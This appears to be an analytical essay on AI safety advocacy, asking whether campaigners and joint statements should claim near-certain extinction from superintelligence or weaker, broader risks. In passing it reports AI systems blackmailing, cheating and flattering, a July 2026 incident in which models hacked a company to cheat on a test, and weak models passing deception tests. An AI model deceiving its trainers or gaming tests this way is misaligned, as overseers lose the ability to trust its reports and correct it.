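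Yudkowsky's pessimism looks sincere. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced that the group's new strategy was "death with dignity". That would be a strange way to recruit people. But he can be sincere and still be wrong, and Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that we all have every incentive to disbelieve Yudkowsky.

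The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is harder to defend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, criticizes it in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is fairly sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he says Yudkowsky and Soares often state or imply the claim without that condition. He has a point, because MIRI hopes somebody will build superintelligence safely one day, so the title, taken literally, overstates their view. Titles have to be short, but people who see only this one will get an exaggerated version of the book's claim.

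### Mild words suggest a mild problem

Soares thinks campaigners who soften their message to sound reasonable end up sounding "fishy." If they really believed that everyone was going to die, he asks, why would they propose a bill asking for annual reports?

Soares's example is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that, by his essay's account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. They did not take his advice, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from politicians such as J.D. Vance, who said regulation would entrench the existing technology companies. He thought they had mistaken a warning about extinction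 for an ordinary attempt to regulate a growing industry.

Soares admits that the episode does not settle the dispute, because he and his friend could each fit it to what they already thought. If anything, it supports his friend's side more, since a bill that fails narrowly gives little reason to expect that a harsher one would have passed. His better reply is that passing a weak bill was never worth much if nobody understood its purpose.

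Yudkowsky also claims that asking for a ban is more popular than asking for less. According to The Argument, he thinks it sounds insane to warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to agree voluntarily to outside audits, and that asking for a ban would at least match the warning. Piper says she has no idea who is right about public opinion.

The strongest version of the argument seems to be that people should state their own estimate of the risk clearly, whether or not it is high. Some people hedge because they are unsure, and it would be wrong to ask them to stop. When Bensinger criticised Anthropic for playing down the danger, a defender of the company replied that its leaders "genuinely believe something different from you". Bensinger answered that he had never asked them to call the situation hopeless, and that they could think they have a chance of aligning superintelligence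 and still tell the public loudly how dangerous the attempt is. He quotes Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks, which he finds unjustifiable from someone who expects very powerful AI soon.

### A large remedy needs a large diagnosis

MIRI regards the way lawmakers compromise as probably its most important argument for stating the strongest claim. Lawmakers mostly work by trading concessions, and Duleba expects this to weaken most AI legislation until it no longer protects anyone. She thinks they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, including their own children. Meanwhile, MIRI asks governments and companies for an "off-switch", meaning the monitoring, controls and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

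The proposed halt is large. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that international monitoring should begin at about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, while companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a version that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. Even so, governments would have to give up a great deal of expected wealth and trust their rivals to do the same.

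But a coalition can demand a ban without claiming that doom is nearly certain, as the superintelligence statement of October 2025 showed. Two campaign groups take the same approach. ControlAI, a nonprofit, seeks an international ban by telling politicians and the public about extinction risk. ControlAI (2025) said that over 90 British politicians backed its campaign statement, which acknowledges that risk. PauseAI US accepts an even wider range of beliefs. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its solutions.

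MIRI could reply that signing a statement is much easier than enforcing a ban. A politician who supports a prohibition because of a vague worry may drop it once enforcement requires sacrifices, or accept an exemption that ruins it. This is plausible, but it shows only that the stated risk has to be serious enough to keep politicians' support through negotiations, and a one in five chance that everyone dies might be serious enough.

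The approach can also put off people who were ready to help. In a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes trying to interest a potential donor in funding AI safety. The donor takes takeover risk very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on the field. The conversation failed because this person equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought would never happen. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in Time was a big factor.

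### Widening what people can say

MIRI wants to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed as cranks. The idea is that when somebody says the most alarming thing in public and respectable people take it seriously, others who were privately worried feel able to speak too. Duleba thinks that discussing a global halt helps even if the proposal remains unpopular.

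The book was partly an attempt to do this. Bensinger argues that the endorsements on its cover would have counted for much less if the title had been timid, because nobody is surprised when a well-known person praises a book called *Smarter Than Us*. Soares reports approaching about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, also praised the book. Even the friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people could say in Washington.

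The book's endorsements are limited evidence for stating the strongest claim. Soares himself says that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that famous people he emailed without an introduction seldom replied. As of mid-2025, members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. AI was also improving quickly, which could have made people more willing to talk about extinction whatever the book was called. And because someone can endorse a book without believing its title, the endorsements make it easier to say that AI might kill everyone, but help much less with saying that it almost certainly will.

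### Taking back a softened message

Suppose a campaigner expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but spends a year telling a senator that the main danger from AI is that it could help terrorists make a virus. When the campaigner returns the next year to talk about superintelligence, the senator may reasonably ask why this did not come up before. She may also have spent the year on a bill about viruses. MIRI accepts that blunt speakers may lose invitations in the short term, but expects them to keep a reputation as "straight shooters" that they can use later.

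People have raised their risk estimates in public without losing credibility. Paul Christiano's earlier optimism probably made his September 2026 warning more persuasive. But he had changed his mind, whereas a campaigner who softened the message on purpose would have to admit to holding something back, which is much more awkward.

Strong claims are also hard to take back. Reviewers were still bringing up Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast fifteen years after its deadline. The book's claim is safer in this respect because it has no date, so it will still be unrefuted if nobody has built superintelligence by 2040. That protects the authors from embarrassment, but also means a doubtful reader cannot check the claim in advance.

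### If the real estimate is 20%

Many people in AI safety put the risk well below 95%. The argument from honesty still applies to someone who puts it at 20%, but that person must say "one in five" rather than "almost certainly". The argument against mild words also applies, almost unchanged. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives, and nobody should describe that in the language of routine regulation. Bensinger gives the example of a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. You would stop your family from boarding it, and if it were the only plane out of a war zone, you would be desperate to find another way out.

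People who put the risk at 20% can also widen the Overton window by stating that number publicly, although they cannot sign a statement that calls disaster nearly certain. They have the same reason not to soften their message, since they too would have to retract the softened version later.

The argument about the size of the remedy is the one that may fail. Let p be the risk if nothing changes. Suppose that a campaign for a ban has a chance s of succeeding and that a ban would remove the risk entirely, while the same money spent on safety research would cut the risk by a fraction f. Then

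reduction from the campaign = s × p

reduction from research = f × p

The campaign is a better use of money than research whenever s, its chance of success, is larger than f, the fraction by which research would cut the risk. A person's estimate of the risk, p, doesn't affect which is better. ControlAI's plan for spending $50 million a year appeared on one forum under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), so s is taken here to be 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and thinks research would cut it by a hundredth expects the campaign to lower it by 9.5 percentage points and research by about one. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks research would cut it by a fifth expects two points from the campaign and four from research. If the second person also put f at a hundredth, they would favour the campaign, expecting two points from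 it and 0.2 from research.

The two sides disagree about the halt mainly because they disagree about whether anything else works. MacAskill grants that someone could put the risk at 10% and still think a global moratorium is the only way to reduce it, but he doesn't know anyone who holds that view. He also thinks a badly designed halt could do harm by letting companies that are behind catch up. The plane analogy leaves this out, because grounding one plane doesn't help a worse airline take off.

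### What the doubtful reviewers endorsed

Several reviewers of the book accept that the risk is serious but reject the near-certainty, and they came to quite different verdicts.

Shlegeris recommends it to general readers. He knows of no other resource for them that is half as good at making the basic case, though he would tell them to skip the last part, on policy. He prefers more incremental measures because he thinks the years before superintelligence will bring many opportunities to reduce the risk. He would have been "entirely on board" with the weaker claim that it is unclear whether we will survive, and that we should demand that developers show an extremely low probability of extinction, which they are not on track to do.

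Piper criticizes the book more harshly but agrees more with its policy. In The Argument, she calls it very important but not very good, and says it proves a fair bit less than it states. But she concludes that no company should be allowed to build superintelligence and that the United States should work with other countries to make sure nobody does. She doubts that the world will agree to a ban without proof of the danger.

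Collier rejects both in *More Was Possible* (2025). She also worries about superintelligence, but argues that the chip controls follow from a very specific set of beliefs, including a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, that the authors barely defend. She advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. She notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommend the book to general audiences, though they are much less certain of its main premise. MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, was disappointed by the arguments and opposes the immediate global halt, but he wants the option to slow AI down later and calls the current situation crazy.

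Bensinger was struck by how much he and such critics agree on. He wrote that if they agree that the companies are irresponsible, that governments should monitor the chips and that a halt might be needed, this matters overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or far higher. Shlegeris replied that the authors had still centred their book on the one claim that he and MacAskill reject. Bensinger answered that critics who share the conclusions that matter for policy should say so more loudly. That is fair, but it also suggests that a joint statement should focus on those shared conclusions. Two authors who believe that doom is nearly certain have good reason to say so in their own book, but much less reason to include that claim in a statement they want Shlegeris to sign.

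## The case for weaker or broader claims

Shlegeris and MacAskill think the risk of extinction from AI is serious but want campaigners to claim less certainty about it. Others question whether extinction should be the main message. Some organisers would give it less emphasis than jobs, children and data centres, because more people care about those. Some policy experts would keep making the extinction argument, but to officials and engineers instead of crowds. Many AI ethics researchers, and some people who build AI, think the extinction claim is wrong or that repeating it does harm.

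### Starting from what people already worry about

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a rally called Stop the AI Race. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about computer chips that probably meant little to passers-by.

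Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks such protests stay small because of their subject. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Left-wing organisers have a rule that campaigns should centre the people most affected, and McCoy defends it on practical grounds, because those people will fight the hardest. Few of them are in AI safety. A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field.

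Transformer describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager uses ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and an older child wants to leave college and work in construction. Any of them might support restraints on AI companies without having heard of alignment. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants AI safety advocates to seek out people who are worried about their children or about data centres. He worries most about extinction, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

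The polling gives him some support. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group Seismic looked at. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, so the paper does not independently confirm the poll. People can also rank extinction low and still believe it is a risk, as the surveys of AI researchers showed. McCoy says that people who talk about present problems may still believe in Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

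Coalition builders see concerns about jobs and children as more than a way to attract supporters. McCoy calls these problems symptoms, and says the disease is a small set of investors and executives gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them. If that is also why companies race towards superintelligence, a union that wins a say over how companies use AI slightly reduces the risk of extinction too. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept only part of this argument, because they think a publicly accountable company that built superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone just as surely as an unaccountable one. On their view, accountability helps only if the public uses it to prevent such a system from being built.

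A rough calculation shows why a broad campaign is tempting anyway. Suppose 1,000 people would campaign to stop superintelligence because they fear extinction, and 20,000 would join a wider campaign about AI. The government then offers new protections for workers and children, but nothing on superintelligence. The wider campaign still leaves more people pressing for the ban if over 5% of its members refuse to go home:

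20,000 × 5% = 1,000

That is a low bar, but the calculation leaves out what the other 95% do. If they tell legislators that the government has now dealt with AI, they could do more damage than if they had never joined.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK helped arrange a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses mainly on current harms. He observed that the vast majority of people in AI safety favour such alliances in theory, but have misgivings when they have to work with a group that doesn't emphasise extinction. He found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with.

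### Protecting expert credibility

Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He published the essay two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, and took the book's title as a hint of how simple the movement's claims would have to be. He thought a movement would endanger AI safety's two assets, authentic public support for regulation and high credibility among experts.

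Leicht's argument about public support starts from a victory in 2025, when 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. A politician who gets calls from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about what the calls suggest about millions of others. If opponents can show that a foundation paid to organise the callers, she learns much less from the calls, and she may start to discount calls that nobody organised.

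Leicht also thinks a movement would get stuck on old demands. Members commit to a specific request and treat any change to it as betrayal, while AI experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see extinction risk fall from 20% to 15%. Leaders who want to change course therefore have no visible evidence to justify it, and supporters may move towards more visible issues.

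This seems to be his best argument, though it works better against some demands than others. He says AI safety has no goal as ambitious as that of the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. Within two months of his essay, the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement offered one. It called for a prohibition that would last until scientists and the public agree to lift it, and that demand does not go out of date when companies change how they train their models. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* looks more like what he feared, since superintelligence is only one of its many subjects.

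The damage to experts would come by association. Few people know the AI safety field well enough to tell its factions apart, so Leicht expects opponents to blame every policy group that shares a protester's cause or donors for that protester's worst remark. The Center for AI Safety, for example, hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

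McCoy calls Leicht's position "anti-politics". He says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Leicht does recommend narrow organised groups that speak for a particular set of people, and he praises Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. He and McCoy could probably agree on many of the groups to fund, but they would disagree about whether to gather those groups into one movement centred on AI safety.

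Shlegeris makes a different case for moderation in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He contrasts "radicals", such as PauseAI and MIRI, who advocate costly restrictions on AI development, with "moderates" like himself, who look for relatively cheap measures that companies could adopt and try to get companies to spend a bit more on them. He argues that the two kinds of work affect a person's thinking differently.

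Moderates spend their days trying to persuade engineers who know a great deal about AI and notice bluffing. They can include every caveat without losing their audience, they often learn something from it, and they don't have to stay on good terms with activists who happen to want the same thing. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who are poorly informed and whose attention they must first catch. Shlegeris thinks many radicals become sloppy as a result and repeat slogans. He also says that none of this is a strong reason to think the moderates' strategy is right, and that he is excited about many radical projects.

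A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning replied that Shlegeris's claim that radicals don't care about differences between companies did not match their experience. PauseAI had recently campaigned about particular testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. The volunteer conceded that it was hard to have a real two-way conversation with people at the leading labs. Another commenter, who agreed with Shlegeris about the dangers of activism, thought the case for taking extinction seriously was unusually strong for a political cause, so campaigners should be able to win while telling only the whole truth.

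Other replies to Shlegeris countered that engineers at an AI company will correct a moderate's technical mistakes, but their corrections also reflect the company's assumptions about what is realistic. They added that the more time someone spends with people he likes, the harder it becomes to see them as doing harm. Shlegeris had already agreed that moderates can become too friendly to companies. When a commenter pointed out that radicals can criticise companies freely, he accepted this as an advantage but said that he could be blunt in private, including in fairly large groups. Private bluntness helps a coalition less than it helps him, because a private warning to a few dozen engineers doesn't create common knowledge the way a joint statement can.

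Yudkowsky replied more harshly that moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He cited a forecast, popular at the foundation Open Philanthropy, that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. Others answered that the forecast covered a wide range of dates and that few people treated it as settled. One commenter made what seems the more useful point, that someone can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods. Shlegeris, who says the companies are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", is a fair example.

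When asked whether his approach had worked, Shlegeris pointed to companies that are researching AI control and plan to adopt some of it. AI control means ways to limit the damage an AI system can do even if its goals are bad. A sceptic thought the companies would have done this anyway because the idea is obvious, but Shlegeris believes his group's work made a big difference to their plans. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, as is generally the case with claims of quiet influence.

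### Objections to extinction talk itself

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper by the AI ethics researchers Gebru, Bender and colleagues. Three days after the letter appeared, they criticised it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They wanted regulators to make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do.

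Their first main complaint was that talk of imaginary digital minds draws attention away from exploited workers, data theft and the growing power of a few companies. The second was that describing AI as a mighty agent exaggerates what it can do and makes the machine seem responsible for harms that its builders cause. When the extinction statement followed in May, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru works, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to focus only on them.

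The distraction complaint can be partly tested. In three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different accounts of AI's risks. Dramatic warnings about the future made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current problems. This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the experiments provide little evidence about grants, newspaper space or the hours a legislature can spend on AI. Those are limited, and Gebru and her colleagues were at least as concerned with regulators as with the public.

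*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction has distracted people from present harms. Even if investment in AI rose along with such talk, the talk may not have caused the rise, because ChatGPT's success could explain both. More investment also need not take attention away from present harms. These are good objections, but they don't show that extinction talk hasn't distracted people.

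According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), some ethics researchers would settle for safety researchers admitting that talk of extinction helps technology companies recruit staff and attract investment, whether or not the danger is real. This should not be hard to admit. *The MisAnthropic Statement* comes close by accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees.

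Safety and ethics researchers have little practice working together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how 3,555 safety and ethics papers treat the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure is less serious than it sounds, because a technical paper on biased hiring software has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

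Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 32 of the remaining 163 papers as confrontation, 59 as real attempts to connect the two fields' problems, and 72 as "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only in words. They note that coexistence lets divided groups build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators, but doesn't resolve their disagreement. A joint statement with a long list of harms has much the same effect, since no signatory has to say how much their own worry matters compared with the others.

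Some critics reject the extinction argument outright, whatever its effects. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their own critics say their work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against the theory. When an AI system behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a sign of alien drives, and when it behaves well, they reply that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. People share cookies for many possible reasons, and we eat them unless we have specific evidence of a murderous motive. They add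 that the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, are distinctly human.

They also dispute the book's analogy between AI training and evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who love ice cream. They say evolution can adjust only the genome, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, so training should give designers much closer control. And they doubt that people will get only one try. They expect a long stage in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to control but unable to take over the world, and engineers can find and fix problems in that time.

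Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to most of this. One pointed out that engineers adjust all those connections with a simple scoring rule, often chosen on a hunch, so being able to change every connection doesn't mean they control what the network learns. Another noted that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being alien, since a single human with that much power and ordinary selfish motives would be frightening enough. A third argued that some dangers can't appear until systems are very capable. A model too weak to deceive its trainers will pass every test for deception, so we can infer little from its good record about a stronger model.

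That last reply answers the charge that the argument is illogical. But if we can learn little about superintelligence from today's systems, then they can't justify near-certainty that it would kill everyone either. They leave a wide range of estimates open, and people within that range could sign a sentence about serious risk much more comfortably than one about certain doom. Barnett and colleagues might not sign either sentence, but they do call flattery and cheating by AI systems concerning. The July 2026 incident, in which models hacked a company to cheat on a test, fits their account of what to worry about as well as it fits MIRI's.

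### Where the disagreement is about facts

Much of this disagreement is about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares opposing experts such as Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, finds that disputes over extinction are about forecasts and causes, not about which outcomes would be good. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) agree that safety and ethics researchers differ over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI, and call this one of their root differences, but they also find a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Evidence won't remove that difference in values, but it could settle much of the argument over what a coalition should say.

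The wording of a joint statement could affect who signs it. Coalition builders expect to gain unions, parents and churches by emphasizing extinction less, while MIRI's supporters expect plain speech to encourage people who already agree in private to say so publicly. Gebru and her colleagues shared several of the pause letter's demands but still denounced it, partly for its language and partly because they distrusted the Future of Life Institute. Better wording would have addressed only the first objection.

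Leicht and the PauseAI volunteer disagree about whether radicals help moderates. The volunteer thinks radicals make an audience easier for moderates to persuade. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct, but thinks it very unlikely when the same donors fund both groups.

Soares expects people to dismiss a mild warning, while Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to turn away from a message about their own deaths. Both could be right if they have different audiences in mind, such as a senator at dinner for Soares and a voter scrolling through a phone for Trippenbach and colleagues.

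People also disagree about which kind of movement has changed policy. When a sceptic suggested that people overstate what populist activism has achieved on complicated problems, Joseph Miller cited the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement in reply. Those movements all included radicals, moderates and well-connected insiders, so we can't tell from their victories alone whose approach to copy.

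## Why people sign, and why some who agree refuse

Some people have signed joint statements they mostly disagreed with, and others have refused to sign statements they agreed with. This makes signatories harder to predict than people tend to assume when they argue over how strongly to word a statement. They tend to assume that people sign what they believe, so that each stronger claim would lose everyone who doubts it.

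### What the pause letter's signatories meant

About a month after the March 2023 pause letter appeared, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, began asking its early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and, hoping for more replies, nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signatories.

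Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

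Three signatories of the letter calling for an AI moratorium signed mainly to draw attention to the issue. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted regulators to act and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably, would have been happy if the public took notice, even if the moratorium failed.

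Their worries varied just as much. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, the treatment of content moderators in poor countries, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction, and he thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems. But they all believed companies were developing AI too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

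We can't tell from these interviews what share of all the signatories thought this way. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and the students did the work for a university course. By the time of the interviews, critics had spent weeks attacking the letter's more dramatic lines, which gave signatories a reason to distance themselves from those lines. Still, Vardi's answer alone shows that a signature is poor evidence of what someone thinks about any particular sentence.

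The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and other new allies of the AI safety movement had endorsed a shared declaration of AI policy priorities, though they don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

Even people in the same company sign for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, and commented that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down together to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed it too, but opposes stopping and expects "a thousand beautiful futures". Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also both signed. Within two months one of them resigned from the company while the other stayed, which readers could not have predicted from the list of signatories.

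### Agreeing and still refusing

In 2025 a group privately circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence. They wanted signatures from people who had done research on AI alignment or extinction risk, mostly outside the leading companies. Some of these researchers agreed with the statement but declined to sign. The organisers then published the objections with their replies, but not how many people had refused.

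Many of the objections were about wording, such as an ambiguous term, a missing caveat, or no mention of the danger a particular researcher cared about most. The organisers replied that nearly everyone would have phrased the text differently, and that few others would probably sign a version that one person loves. Adding one researcher's favourite topic makes the text less acceptable to the next. Late changes also take a lot of work, because the organisers have to ask everyone who has already signed whether they still agree. The organisers advised people to sign the short text and publish their caveats separately.

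The organisers accepted one objection as a good reason not to sign, which is that a statement misdescribes a researcher's views even though the researcher agrees with its core. They only asked such researchers to consider how else they would make their opinion widely known, since that might otherwise require writing a bestseller.

Other researchers feared that signing would mean supporting a permanent ban. The organisers answered that the text did not mention permanence and that no politician can make a ban impossible to repeal. The organisers wanted a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or ozone-damaging chemicals. A reader pointed out that some people do want a permanent ban and that a signatory would be allying with them. The reader preferred a phrase such as "some form of global ban or pause".

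A related complaint was that the text gave no way to lift the ban. The organisers believed that any ban can be lifted, because scientists and the public can change their minds and press for repeal. They admitted that this can take too long, citing nuclear power as an example. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases once it is safe would see that as quite a large concession. The Future of Life Institute handled this worry better in its 2025 statement by including the conditions for lifting the prohibition in the sentence that people sign.

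Some researchers agreed about the facts but did not want to take a position on policy. Others thought the safety community had a limited supply of goodwill and political access, and some of them wanted to save it until a disaster made governments listen. The organisers replied that a government will handle a crisis badly if nobody has prepared it, and that the 2023 extinction statement was still helping them in conversations two years later. They also argued that staying silent is harmful, because well-funded opponents will keep telling the public that only a fringe wants a ban.

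Advocates of signing are right that staying silent has drawbacks, but signing can have them too. A researcher who advises a ministry on testing rules might lose influence with the minister by endorsing a ban, and only that researcher can judge how likely this is. The argument for waiting seems weaker, since people who sign now can still speak up after a disaster.

Finally, some people felt they were not expert enough to sign, or did not want to be exposed. The organisers suggested printing each person's role beside their name, so that nobody would have to pose as an expert. For people afraid of standing alone, they proposed a promise to sign once enough others had.

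One commenter thought the organisers, who had apparently written a statement and then asked researchers to sign it, should first have asked the researchers what sort of statement they would accept. The commenter argued that organisers are bad at guessing what researchers will sign, because good researchers care whether a sentence is literally true, while organisers also care how it will look in the press. The commenter believed that the drafters of the extinction statement had spent a long time revising theirs with this in mind.

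This is good advice for anyone who mainly wants signatures, but it is less helpful to people who want a particular demand, because several rounds of objections may remove it from the text. The organisers wanted experts to endorse a ban. If they had started by asking what everyone could accept, they might have ended up with a second extinction statement.

Vardi and these researchers seem to disagree about what a signature means. He signed because he thought the letter would do some good overall, while they wanted the text to be accurate. A list of signatories therefore depends partly on how strict people are about what they sign, and it may leave out careful people who hold the view in question more firmly than some who signed.

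### Whether stronger wording shrinks the list

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks *Pacing the Frontier* said as much as it could without losing signatures. It asked only for the tools to slow AI development, so people could sign even if they thought it too early to use them. Its drafters also chose the word "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown" and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz would have liked them to be more explicit, but believes they would have lost many signatures if they had used the word "stop".

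Nate Soares wanted the employees to say that society "may need the option to stop" before automated AI research accelerates out of control. He argued that the words "may need" already kept signatories from committing to anything definite. Mowshowitz agreed that people ought to be able to sign this but doubted that they would.

He may well be right, but this is an informed guess, since nobody offered the employees both versions. Even the softer wording did not attract most of them. According to a count from the day of publication, quoted by thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's, and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Those who had not signed were not necessarily opposed, since some had probably not heard of the statement on its first day. The list grew afterwards, and the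 blogger Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

Better evidence comes from how the same people respond to different texts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement. In 2025 Max Tegmark personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, and by his account none did. In July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

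Tegmark explains the first two results by dividing the AI safety community into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically think somebody is bound to build it, because of competition, weak regulation or China, so they would rather their own company or country got there first. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. Both camps could sign the extinction statement. He says one key aim of the 2025 statement was to make people aware of how the camps differ.

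If that was the aim, losing the chief executives was partly a success. The statement also attracted over 71,000 signatures, so the stronger demand changed who signed but did not produce a short list. This comparison gives little evidence about the effect of stating a higher risk, however, because the preamble to the 2025 statement mentioned extinction only as a possibility. A statement that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might lose different signatories, including many in Camp B who put the risk at 20%.

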